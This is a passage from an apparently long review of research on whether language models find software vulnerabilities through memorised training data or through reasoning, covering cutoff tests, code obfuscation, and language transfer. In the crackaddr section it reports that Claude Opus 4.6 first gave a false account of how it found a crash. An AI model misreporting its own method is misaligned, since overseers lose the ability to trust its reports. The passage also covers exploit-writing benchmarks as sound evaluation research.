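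The paper concludes that 84% of the nominally contaminated samples carry no usable memory of the flaw, but its own counts add up to only about 45%. Of 281 such samples, 88 have the wrong CWE label and 49 come from LineVul. Eleven are in both groups, which leaves 126 distinct samples. A model could also still learn from a sample with the wrong CWE label that its function is vulnerable. The share could be higher because samples from MegaVul, another collection, often contain a different function from the one in the test, but the paper doesn't count these mismatches.

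A matching CVE number is a poor measure of exposure, so studies that sort flaws by it may count many as familiar when the vulnerable code was not in the model's training data. Such errors would make any effect of recall look smaller than it is.

### New projects and new bug classes

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tested the effect of prior exposure with 30,637 Java methods (functions) from more than 700 projects, relating to 1,740 CVEs. For the cutoff comparison, eight language models each judged 200 methods from the later part of the collection. The table shows four of these models. If recall had helped, the F1 score should fall when only flaws published after the training cutoff are counted.

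| Model | Training cutoff | Share of the full test set published before the cutoff | F1, all 200 methods | F1, after the cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Only DeepSeek-V3's score fell, although the paper's text says that all four rose. Of the four models not shown, three scored higher and one scored the same. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the flaws from before the cutoff were harder.

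The changes are too small to support that explanation. If the sample resembled the full test set, the difference between GPT-4o's two scores comes from only about 25 methods. F1 also depends on how many of the methods are vulnerable. About 17% are vulnerable in the whole collection, so a model that flagged every method would score 0.29. At 20%, the same model would score 0.33 without being any better at finding flaws. The audit found no sign of a large recall effect, but it couldn't have detected a small one.

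The collection has better evidence about other kinds of exposure. Szolnoki and Antal fine-tuned four small models and varied which examples they left out of the training portion. In the random split, methods from one project can appear in both training and testing. The other splits test the models on projects, bug classes or dates that the training portion didn't include.

| Fine-tuned model | Random split, F1 | New projects, F1 | New bug classes, F1 | Later flaws, F1 |
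|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.345 | 0.171 |
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.000 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.159 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | Not reported | 0.335 |

All four models did worse on new projects. They may have relied on familiarity with a codebase, or on something closer to recall, since one project often contains several nearly identical methods. DeepSeek-Coder's score hardly changed on later flaws, but it lost most of its performance on new projects. A test that used only dates would have missed how much it depended on the projects in its training examples.

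The pattern varies by model. UniXcoder's performance fell more on later flaws than on new projects. The test sets may also contain different shares of vulnerable methods. CodeBERT's scores of zero overstate its decline. It stopped flagging any methods, but on new projects its confidence scores still ranked them about as well as UniXcoder's did.

These results show how small classifiers perform without labelled examples from a project, but the models' original training may have included the code of the "new" projects. The results therefore don't show how a large model would perform on a project that was absent from its training data.

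### When older and newer flaws set different tasks

PentestEval tests nine models on the steps of a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, using 346 tasks across 12 simulated websites. Yang and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether their flaws became public before or after each model's training cutoff, and report that the models did not consistently score higher on flaws from before the cutoff. The scores below are averages across the nine models. Each step has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

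| Step | Flaws public before the cutoff | Later or unpublished flaws | Models that did better on the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| Remove those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 of 9 |
| Choose what to attack next | 0.45 | 0.31 | 7 of 9 |
| Write a working exploit | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 of 9 |
| Correct a faulty exploit | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 of 9 |

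No advantage holds across all the steps, but the separate results are very consistent. Every model was better at listing weaknesses that were public before its cutoff than later ones, by 0.10 to 0.30. Listing is the step closest to discovery, so at first this looks like evidence of prior exposure.

However, the models compiled the lists from web searches, not from memory. Each model wrote the queries, and a program ran them and gathered the results. The second group contains flaws with later CVEs, but also 83 weaknesses with no CVE record, which are much harder to find by searching. The models found only 17% of those 83 on average. The gap may therefore reflect how well people had documented each weakness on the web, regardless of what the models saw in training.

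The reversal for exploits probably has a similar cause. In that step, the models received a description of the flaw, so they didn't have to find or remember it. The second group includes simple problems such as weak passwords, which may be easier to exploit than older software flaws with complicated requirements. Prior exposure is unlikely to have made the models worse.

One website contained a zero-day with no public documentation, and none of the nine models found it. This fits the explanation that models rely on prior exposure, but it is only one flaw, and the models also had no source code to reason about.

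A study can also count the same few new flaws many times. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 45 tasks in building exploits for known Linux and Windows flaws. Across all combinations of agent and model, 16 attempts in each setting involved a flaw published after the model's cutoff. Those 16 attempts covered only three flaws, and 10 of the attempts involved the same Windows flaw.

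Of the 16 attempts, 13 were on Windows. Without an example exploit to start from, the agents succeeded in 3 of 220 attempts on Windows and 34 of 275 on Linux, or 7.5% overall. At those rates, about 3% of attempts would be expected to succeed in a group with 13 on Windows and 3 on Linux. Newer flaws would therefore seem harder to exploit, with less than half the overall success rate, even if exposure had no effect. For this reason, Jang and colleagues did not report a combined rate.

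### Removing security material from training

A more direct way to test the effect of exposure is to change the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks to limit misuse, and it also tested a version trained with that material included.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for the version with no material removed and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

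Both versions attempted the same tasks, so this comparison avoids the main problem with cutoff studies, where one set of flaws may be harder than the other. The drop of 9.5 points is good evidence that security-related training helps. The remaining improvement suggests that most of the progress came from other training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes that other training as much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. This fits Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview's security skills came from general improvements.

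The result still doesn't show how well a model would do with no prior exposure to security. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about past flaws, bug classes and well-known projects. Ordinary programming material also contains security information, such as bug fixes in a project's history and warnings in manuals. The 9.5 points therefore probably underestimate the total contribution of prior exposure.

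Moonshot's cuts also make it hard to separate the effects of knowledge and practice. The company removed material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Practising attacks on programs might have made a model better at following program state, which would count as reasoning, as well as teaching it more about particular flaws. Testing a third version, with the text removed but the practice tasks kept, would help to separate the two effects.

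It is also unclear how much of the test measures discovery. InternetUA describes it as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, whereas Maier says it measures the ability to write working exploits. With a single score for both steps, readers can't tell how much of the 9.5-point gap comes from each. The released model might find as many flaws as the other version but turn fewer of them into working exploits. Moonshot could check this by scoring discovery separately, then giving both versions the same flaws to exploit.

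### Which grades of exposure do these tests cover?

Cutoff comparisons address only the first of the five grades of exposure, which is exposure to the flaw itself. The studies found no clear sign that recall explains much of the models' performance, though most tested models that were poor at the task. Jang and colleagues tested more capable agents, but on too few new flaws for a useful comparison.

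JavaVulBench's other splits address familiarity with codebases and bug classes, but only for small models and labelled examples. The Kimi experiment reduced exposure to security material in general, which probably covers both particular flaws and bug classes, so its results can't show which mattered more. None of these studies varied the platform or language while keeping the flaws the same.

A stronger cutoff test would use projects that began after a model's training ended. The training data could then contain neither the flaw nor the codebase, unless the developers had copied older code. It would still cover the language and many of the libraries the projects used, and flaws in new projects might be easier to find because fewer people had audited the code. Running the same test on a second model with a later cutoff would help correct for that difference in difficulty.

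## Do models find a known flaw when its code has been made unrecognisable?

Researchers can also test for recall by taking a known flaw, changing how its code looks without changing what the program does, and asking the model to find it again. In the three-file program described earlier, they might rename `len`, `total` and all three functions. The limit of 256, the added 8 and the size of the buffer would stay the same, so a model that found the flaw by connecting those facts could do so again, but a model that had read about the flaw and recognised it by a function's name could no longer recognise it that way.

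The test works only if the altered program behaves like the original and still contains the flaw, which researchers usually check by running both versions on the same inputs. The altered code must also be about as easy to follow as the original, which is much harder to achieve. Otherwise, a model may miss the flaw because the code is harder to understand, rather than because it doesn't recognise the code.

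### Opus 4.6 and crackaddr

In 2026 Iozzo ran this test on Claude Opus 4.6 with one of the most discussed flaws in software security. Mark Dowd, a researcher, found the flaw in 2002 by reading the code of `crackaddr`, a function that processes email addresses in the mail program Sendmail. In 2011 Thomas Dullien presented it as a challenge to people who build automatic analysis tools. DARPA then used a variant in its Cyber Grand Challenge, where only one of the seven finalists' systems solved it in 2016.

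The function copies an address into a buffer and keeps a limit on how far it may write. At certain points it lowers the limit to reserve space for a character it will need later, then raises it again. In one case, it raises the limit without having lowered it first. Each time this happens, the limit moves a little further, until it is past the end of the buffer. No single step looks dangerous, so to see the flaw, a reader has to follow the limit through many passes of a loop and notice that the function raises it more often than it lowers it.

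| Version given to Opus 4.6 | Time to find the flaw or a crash | Did it recognise the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Original source code | Under 4 minutes | Yes |
| Rewritten source code | Under 4 minutes | Yes |
| Ordinary compiled program | Under 4 minutes | Yes |
| Obfuscated program | About 45 minutes | No |

A compiled program is the set of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. An obfuscated one has been deliberately made hard to read. Opus found a crash in the obfuscated version by trying inputs, but it first gave a false explanation of how it had found the crash. Its description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of whether it reasoned about the code.

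Opus was more than ten times as fast when it recognised the flaw, which may be a sign of recall. The first three versions all kept the function's name, `crackaddr`, which is famous mainly because of this flaw, so the rewrite and the compiled program were barely disguised. We can't tell from these three successes whether Opus traced the limit or remembered the answer.

The fourth version both removed the name and made the code hard to read, so either change could have caused the delay. A readable version with a different function name would have helped separate the two effects. The model's eventual success isn't good evidence of reasoning, because an ordinary fuzzer running on a laptop can crash a simplified version of `crackaddr` within minutes. The test also covered only one model and one flaw, and people have written far more about that flaw than about most CVEs.

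The most important control missing from Iozzo's test is an equally obfuscated flaw that nobody has ever published. Suppose someone put a new flaw of the same kind into an unpublished program. If Opus took 5 minutes to find it in the plain version and 45 minutes in the obfuscated one, obfuscation alone would explain the delay. If Opus took 40 minutes on the plain version and 45 on the obfuscated one, it would probably have been fast on the plain `crackaddr` because it recognised the code. Iozzo's result is consistent with both outcomes.

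### Renaming makes unfamiliar tasks harder too

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) included this kind of control in an experiment outside security. They studied models that write specifications in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system should behave. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, each on a different half of 111 test tasks, so each task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They then replaced the names in the tasks with random ones.

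Renaming lowered the share of correct answers by 4.9 percentage points on tasks the model had not been trained on, where memory of the task could not have helped. On tasks it had been trained on, the share fell by about 8.2 points, which is 3.3 points more. About 60% of the larger drop would therefore probably have occurred without any memory of the task. Researchers who tested only familiar tasks might have attributed the whole drop to recall.

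These figures are imprecise, and the extra 3.3 points could be due to chance. For a second model, Gemma 4 31B, renaming lowered the score on new tasks by only 1.3 points, which could also be chance. We therefore can't assume that the effect is the same size in different models.

The grading method can also cause scores to drop after renaming. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, mostly because the test required exact names that the task descriptions had left out. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the specifications by their behaviour, on the 90 tasks where this was possible, the score fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%. CyberGym avoids this problem because it checks whether an input crashes the program, which doesn't depend on the names in the code.

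Renaming may also fail to stop a model from recalling answers it was trained on. Training Qwen on a task raised the probability it assigned to the correct answer. After renaming, about three-quarters of this gain remained on the parts of the answer that the renaming had not changed.

Renaming variables can make models worse at following code even when there is no flaw to find. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on CRUXEval's short Python functions. GPT-5.2 predicted what the programs would do with 99% accuracy, but with only about 76% after the variables were renamed. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the original programs, and its accuracy fell less when they were changed. GPT-5.2 may have relied on names to follow the code, but CRUXEval is public, so the model may also have memorised some of the answers.

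### CyberGym flaws in rewritten code

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on recent models, using flaws from CyberGym. The researchers gave agents altered versions of the affected projects without describing the flaw. They tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in nine combinations of model and harness.

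Some changes were mechanical, such as renaming variables, while others imitated how programmers reorganise code during ordinary development. The researchers ran each project's own tests, compared the original and changed versions on inputs gathered during 48 hours of fuzzing, and confirmed that the original crash still occurred. These checks were careful, but they don't prove that the two versions always behave the same way.

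On average, the agents succeeded in 32.8% of attempts on the original code, 26.9% after simple changes and 19.1% after the development-style changes. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Comments removed | 53.3% |
| Names changed | 30.0% |
| Average of six simple changes | 45.0% |
| Average of 21 development-style changes | 36.8% |

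Changing the names more than halved the success rate, but weaker recall is only one possible reason. A language model chose the new names, and some were misleading, so the change both removed helpful names and added false hints. Removing comments also removes information that a careful reader could use. In the XNU flaw, for example, a comment stated the rule that the comparison below it violated.

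Zhu and colleagues also told GPT-5.6 Sol which change they had made and let it rewrite the code before searching for the flaw. This raised its success rate on code with simple changes by an average of 25.9 points. It could work out what the variables did and give them meaningful names again. This suggests that the original names had helped it read the code, although it may also have recognised the project and remembered some of the names.

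The effect of the development-style changes is harder to explain by recall. The changes went beyond renaming, and the model could often still identify the project. If it had only been recalling where the flaw was, a modest reorganisation should have made little difference.

Two real versions of Mongoose, a networking library, contain the same flaw and behave the same way, but one has two related function calls in separate files. The agent connected the calls and found the flaw in the version that kept them together. In the other, it followed false leads until its budget ran out. We would expect this from a model that reasons across code but often misses connections between distant parts.

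The choice of tasks probably makes the average drop look too large. Zhu and colleagues selected flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code within 20 minutes, so the original versions happened to suit this model and almost any other version would tend to suit it less. They also tested the opposite of four of the changes, for example by merging code that the usual change would separate, and these opposite changes tended to lower success too. Either selection or familiarity with the exact code in the original repository could explain this.

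A fairer design would choose flaws that the model can find in at least one version of the code, original or altered, and would include more of them. The success rates mostly differ by multiples of 3.3 points, which suggests about 30 runs per condition, several of them on the same flaw.

Even with up to four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 42% on six of the altered versions, still about 20 points below its result on the original code. In a sample of its failures, the model had usually submitted an input that didn't work and then stopped. It ran out of budget in only 20% of them.

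### Why renaming hardly mattered in another test

In a different set of tasks, renaming had almost no effect. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, altered 16 Python challenges in which a model has to recover hidden text. They tested 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 1,040 attempts on each kind of change.

| What the researchers added | Solved with original names | Solved after renaming |
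|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| Several kinds of redundant code and comments | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Most of these challenges were easy. Honarvar and colleagues chose ones that earlier models could solve reliably, and three of the 16 only required running a supplied program. A model can solve a challenge without helpful names when there is so little to work out.

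Renaming lowered scores by 7 to 8 points when the programs also contained redundant code. Names may matter more when a model must search through a lot of code, which could help explain the much larger drop on CyberGym's projects. However, the uncertainty ranges for these results overlap or touch, so the pattern isn't certain. In the last row, the obfuscation tool replaced the names anyway, so renaming them beforehand could hardly matter.

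The models rarely gave wrong answers to the altered challenges. In 97.9% of failures, they reached the limit of 200,000 tokens. They also made nearly twice as many tool calls when the researchers added several kinds of redundant code. Opus 4.6 similarly needed much more work on the obfuscated `crackaddr`, but it found a crash after 45 minutes, which a test with a short time limit would have recorded as a failure.

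### When changing the code improves detection

Altering code sometimes leads a model to find a flaw it had missed in the original. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 565 vulnerable files in four languages. To succeed, a model had to name the right type of flaw. The percentages below are shares of all comparisons between an original file and an altered one.

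| Language | Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity, used for blockchain programs | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 7.5% | 6.7% |

The losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so the overall detection rates changed by less than 3 points. Individual results were much less stable, especially in C. The models had named the right type of flaw in only about 15% of the original C files, so the 8.4% they lost, shown in the table, is more than half of what they had found. In Solidity, they had named the right type in about 58% of the original files and lost fewer than a fifth of those.

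Li and colleagues suggest that some changes helped the models by removing misleading cues. That is plausible, but many of these models may have been unsure, so almost any change to the text could have altered their answers in either direction. The averages also combine kinds of change that had very different effects. The most drastic one caused most detections in C and C++ to fail, while milder ones had little overall effect.

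The models did better when they only had to say whether a file was vulnerable. One Qwen model with 14 billion parameters flagged 39% of the original C files and 80% of those in which the names in the code were meaningless. The increase may not reflect better detection, because every file contained a flaw and the model may simply have been more likely to flag strange-looking code.

The study also included the agents GitHub Copilot and Codex, which generally did better than the plain models. But they too missed some flaws in the changed code that they had found in the original, and found others that they had missed. GPT-4o changed the code, and any mistakes it made could have removed a flaw or introduced another.

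Most of the 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and such results become outdated quickly. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 on altered vulnerable code. GPT-4 did poorly, while the newer models found many more of the flaws, even in samples written to get past GPT-4. The weakness of older models may therefore explain part of the apparent dependence on familiar-looking code in earlier studies.

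### Removing names from code with unpublished flaws

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the control missing from Iozzo's experiment. The researchers asked GPT-6 Sol to look for new flaws in 12 compiled parts of Windows, whose source code is not public. They ran the search with and without symbols, the original names of functions and data.

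GPT-6 Sol found 44 distinct flaws without symbols, 37% fewer than its average of 70 with them. Most of these flaws were probably unpublished. In the main comparison of seven models, which included symbols, prior exposure to a public update could explain at most 27 of 248 findings. Recall of particular flaws is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, and losing the symbols probably hurt the search in some other way.

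Without the names, the model ran about 45% more experiments per search in the parts of Windows that handle file systems, but crashes per 100 experiments fell from 4.0 to 1.5. The names may have helped it work out what the code did and choose better experiments. They may also have helped it connect the code to what it had learned about Windows from manuals and security articles, which would be familiarity with Windows rather than recall of a specific flaw.

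The size of the drop is uncertain. Kim and colleagues ran the full search three times with symbols but only once without them, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 54%. They found no clear drop outside the file-system code.

The test would provide better evidence about recall if it also measured how removing names affects detection of flaws that were public before the model's training cutoff. If detection dropped much more for those flaws than for unpublished ones, that would suggest that the names had helped the model remember them. Kim and colleagues have already dated the public fixes for 228 flaws in these parts of Windows, so the test would mainly need a model trained after many of those fixes appeared.

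With open-weight models, researchers could also measure memorisation directly, because a model tends to assign a high probability to text it has memorised. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) altered programs from two public collections of bugs, asked seven models to repair them, and measured the probability each model assigned to the code. If a model succeeds mostly on the code to which it assigns the highest probability, recall becomes a more likely cause. But simple, conventional code also gets a high probability, so researchers would still need similar unpublished code for comparison.

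## Does the ability carry over to less familiar languages and platforms?

Renaming a program's functions makes it harder to recognize but doesn't change its language or platform. GPT-6 Sol found 44 flaws in Windows without the original names, but people have written a great deal about Windows. To learn how much a model depends on knowing a platform, researchers need a way to identify software that appeared less often in its training data, so they can test the model on it.

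### Measuring familiarity

Researchers can estimate a model's familiarity with a platform from the amount of public code for it, the number of published flaw reports, or its age. All three probably rise with the amount of relevant training data, but none measures it directly.

Model developers often remove duplicate files, filter out code they consider poor, and repeat sources they value, so a language with twice as much public code may not take up twice as much of the training data. Published totals don't help much either. *Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026) reports that the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder came to 5.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code. A researcher can't tell from that figure how much of the code was, say, firmware for medical devices.

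The number of reported flaws in a platform and the platform's age are both unreliable measures of how much public material exists about it. The number of reports depends on how many people have searched for flaws and whether the vendor publishes what they find, and a report may be anything from a single line in a database to the subject of dozens of articles. An old platform has had longer to accumulate public code and discussion, but the manuals for a thirty-year-old industrial controller may be available only to customers.

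The measures can also rank languages differently. C# is widely used, but REEF, a collection of vulnerability fixes from 2016 to 2023, has only 1,529 entries for it, compared with 3,187 for Go and 5,797 for Python. C# would therefore rank as less familiar than Go by number of flaw reports, but might rank as more familiar by amount of public code.

A closer estimate would be the probability that an open-weight model assigns to samples of a platform's code, although simple code also gets a high probability.

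### A model trained on C and Python, then tested on Java

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained an open model with 7 billion parameters to write out its reasoning about program state before giving a verdict. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the reasoning for it to imitate. The researchers discarded reasoning that ended in a wrong verdict and wrote extra guidance to help the larger models with bug classes they often got wrong.

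The training examples ranged from short functions written for testing to long functions from real projects, and some flaws involved several files. The researchers also included repaired versions of the code so that the model would learn to tell a flaw from its repair.

This specialised training covered Python, C and C++. Nie and colleagues then tested the model on Java and on bug classes they had excluded from training. They report that, unlike non-reasoning models, it generalised to both.

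The Java result doesn't show how a model would perform on a language absent from its training. The base model's original training probably included a great deal of Java, including articles about Java security. Nie and colleagues argue that the generalisation came from their own training, because the base model did poorly. But a poor score can also mean that the base model had relevant knowledge and couldn't apply it. The specialised training on C and Python may have taught it a method that it could then combine with what it had already learned about Java.

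That would still be evidence for the reasoning explanation, since a method learned in one language worked in another. The evidence is limited, however, because the larger models' reasoning examples also contained facts about security. Nie and colleagues say that filtering out wrong answers helped the small model learn correct knowledge as well as the structure of the reasoning. Comparing the small model with its base can't separate the effects of the knowledge from those of the reasoning. A fairer comparison would include a version trained on the same security facts as reference text, with no worked reasoning.

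The new bug classes may not have been very new either, because training can leave out one class but include a close relative. For example, CWE has separate entries for overflowing a buffer on the stack and on the heap, two areas of a program's memory, but someone reading the code finds both flaws in much the same way.

Nie and colleagues also found that this task didn't need longer reasoning or repeated samples, but GPT-5 gained a lot on CyberGym from its thinking mode. Perhaps most flaws in the VulnLLM-R tests took only a few steps to trace. If so, the Java result is weak evidence about flaws that can only be found by connecting facts far apart in the code.

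### Seven languages

If familiarity with a language mattered most, models should score highest in the languages with the most public code and vulnerability reports. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on seven languages using the REEF collection. After cleaning, the dataset had 20,165 functions, about half vulnerable and half repaired.

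The best model was GPT-4o, which the researchers had fine-tuned on part of the collection and prompted with worked examples. It judged 72.0% of the test functions correctly, compared with 60.4% for CodeT5P, the best of the smaller models. In a second test, it had to pick out the vulnerable lines within a function. This test was scored by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged lines that are vulnerable and R is the share of vulnerable lines found. The table shows GPT-4o's best and worst language in each test.

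| Language | Entries in REEF | GPT-4o's result | Functions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3,187 | 80.8% of functions correct (highest) | 292 |
| Python | 5,797 | 66.3% of functions correct (lowest) | 329 |
| JavaScript | 5,066 | F1 of 0.782 on lines (highest) | 246 |
| C# | 1,529 | F1 of 0.435 on lines (lowest) | 13 |

The number of known flaws doesn't explain why GPT-4o did better on Go than on Python. Python has more entries, and the researchers also fine-tuned the model on slightly more Python functions (2,625 against 2,323), yet it did 14.5 points worse on Python. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for Go and Python being the best and worst of seven languages.

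The low C# score looks more like what the exposure explanation predicts, but it comes from only 13 functions.

Shu and colleagues point out that programs in different languages tend to have different flaws. C and C++ programs often have memory errors, while Python programs more often have mistakes in business logic or in the handling of outside input. A mistake in business logic can be impossible to recognise without knowing what the program is supposed to do. This could explain Python's low score even if the models are equally familiar with all the languages.

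The test was also weak evidence about unfamiliar languages, because the fine-tuning included all seven and most of the flaws were probably public before GPT-4o's cutoff in October 2023. The researchers split the functions at random within each language, so the vulnerable version of a function could have been in the training set and the repaired version in the test set.

Shu and colleagues found no significant improvement from using reasoning models, but they tested general reasoning models on isolated functions. Longer reasoning can't help when the fact that determines whether a function is vulnerable lies outside it. Nie and colleagues trained a model to reason about vulnerabilities in particular, which may explain why VulnLLM-R seems to conflict with this finding. In Lira and colleagues' study of callers and callees, the Python and C++ samples were too small for the results by language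 to settle whether the ability carries over.

### Android, smart contracts and connected devices

Comparing platforms is harder than comparing languages because researchers usually have to take each platform's flaws from a different collection. Kouliaridis and colleagues tested 11 models on four collections of code, covering Android phones, smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and connected devices such as sensors and cameras. They tested only Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 on all four collections. They tested the other nine models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, only on the smallest.

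| Collection | Code | Who or what labelled the flaws | Kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVDAndro | 13,750 samples from real Android apps | Automatic scanning tools | Ten mobile categories from 2016 |
| Vulcorpus | 100 Android samples written for testing | The researchers who wrote them | Ten mobile categories from 2024 |
| IR-Fuzz | About 4,000 files of Ethereum contracts | People, using set patterns | Eight smart-contract types |
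| IoTvulCode | Over 66,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, plus safe ones | Three static analysis tools | Mostly memory and input errors |

No model was consistently best. Kouliaridis and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model to suit each platform. The data can't show whether the platform caused the best model to vary, because the bug classes and labelling also differed between platforms.

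Differences in the mix of bugs can easily produce a gap in detection rates between platforms. Suppose a model finds 70% of memory errors and 30% of missing permission checks, whatever the platform. If memory errors make up 80% of the flaws on one platform and 20% on another, and missing permission checks make up the rest, the model's overall detection rates will be 62% and 38%. Familiarity would play no part in this 24-point gap, which would disappear if we compared detection rates for memory errors alone.

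Labelling matters just as much. When a scanning tool labels code as vulnerable or safe, a model's correct answers are counted as errors wherever the tool is wrong. Suppose a model classifies 80% of samples correctly, but 20% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model would match the labels only 68% of the time. A platform with poor labels would therefore look harder than one with good labels.

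Li and colleagues' obfuscation study shows that ranking models' performance by platform can be misleading. The models tested named the right type of flaw far more often in Solidity than in C. Solidity is much younger and has far less public code, so exposure to the language can't explain that result. The Solidity flaws were probably easier to classify.

Kouliaridis and colleagues provide more direct evidence on familiarity. They tried retrieval, which searches a collection of documents for related text and adds it to the prompt. For one Android category, weaknesses in an app's supply chain, Code Llama's detection rate rose from 30% to 100%, though Vulcorpus has only ten samples per category, so the increase was from 3 flaws to 10. This suggests that retrieved text can sometimes make up for knowledge a model lacks, although the task becomes much easier if that text describes the same mistake.

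### Hints that work on one set of code and fail on another

Written advice can also make a model worse. Cázares (2026), in *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent*, gave three models "cheatsheets" describing the typical signs of a flaw and of safe code. The paper tests what Cázares calls the router hypothesis, that models match a problem to a stored pattern instead of working out the answer. This hypothesis is similar to the part of the exposure explanation that concerns bug classes.

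The cheatsheets worked very well on artificial code from another language model. One task was to spot a program that queries a database once for every item in a list when a single query would do, which wastes time but isn't a vulnerability. GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score on this task rose from 28.6% to 96.8%. Llama 3.3 had scored 87.5% without help, and Cázares suggests that its training data contained more examples of this pattern. That may be true, but it is a guess based on the score rather than on a record of either model's training data.

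Cázares then used cheatsheets on real Python code from vulnerability fixes. In SQL injection, text from outside the program becomes part of a database command. In path traversal, a request reaches files outside the folder it should be limited to.

| Flaw | Model | F1 without cheatsheet | F1 with cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | GPT-OSS-120B | 61.5% | 48.9% |
| SQL injection | Llama 3.3 | 63.4% | 50.0% |
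| SQL injection | Gemma 4 31B | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Path traversal | GPT-OSS-120B | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| Path traversal | Llama 3.3 | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Path traversal | Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 71.4% |

All six scores fell. Cázares revised the cheatsheets for GPT-OSS-120B using the model's mistakes on the real code, and its scores were even lower, at 41.7% and 52.2%.

Cázares reports a drop of up to 58 points between artificial and real code, but that figure compares different bug classes. There was no artificial test for SQL injection or path traversal, so Cázares used the scores from a test on hardcoded passwords, which are much easier to spot. The comparison with and without a cheatsheet is more useful because the bug class stays the same.

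Even that comparison is unreliable, because GPT-OSS-120B's two scores with the first cheatsheet probably come from a different set of samples. Each test was supposed to use 15 vulnerable and 15 safe samples, but no set of answers to those 30 samples can produce an F1 of 48.9% or 58.0%. This also weakens the claim that the revised cheatsheets did worse than the originals. The other models' scores fell in all four comparisons, but with so few samples, each drop could be chance.

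If the effect is real, a simple explanation is that a list of typical signs directs the model's attention to those signs, which helps when the flaws have them and hurts otherwise. This supports the view that models can rely heavily on patterns, at least when a prompt tells them to. It doesn't show that they do so without such a prompt, and all three models did better on the real code without one.

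### Can one set of audits teach another?

A cheatsheet mostly describes what flaws look like, while an audit playbook also describes how to search for them, such as which parts of a project to inspect first and what evidence to collect before reporting a flaw. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own playbooks from scratch.

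One agent audited a project with a known flaw. A second compared its findings with the published report, and a third edited the playbook to correct the failures. The researchers instructed the third agent to turn failures into general advice and to avoid memorising project names or details of particular flaws. They repeated this on 813 flaws published from 2023 to 2025, then froze the playbooks and tested them on 371 flaws published from January to April 2026, without changing the model's weights at any point.

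GPT-5.4 found 6 of the 371 flaws (1.6%) without a playbook and 23 (6.2%) with the one it had developed. GLM-5.1's count rose from 36 to 42, which could be due to chance. These rates are low partly because an agent got credit only for the flaw in the published report, and other real flaws it found didn't count.

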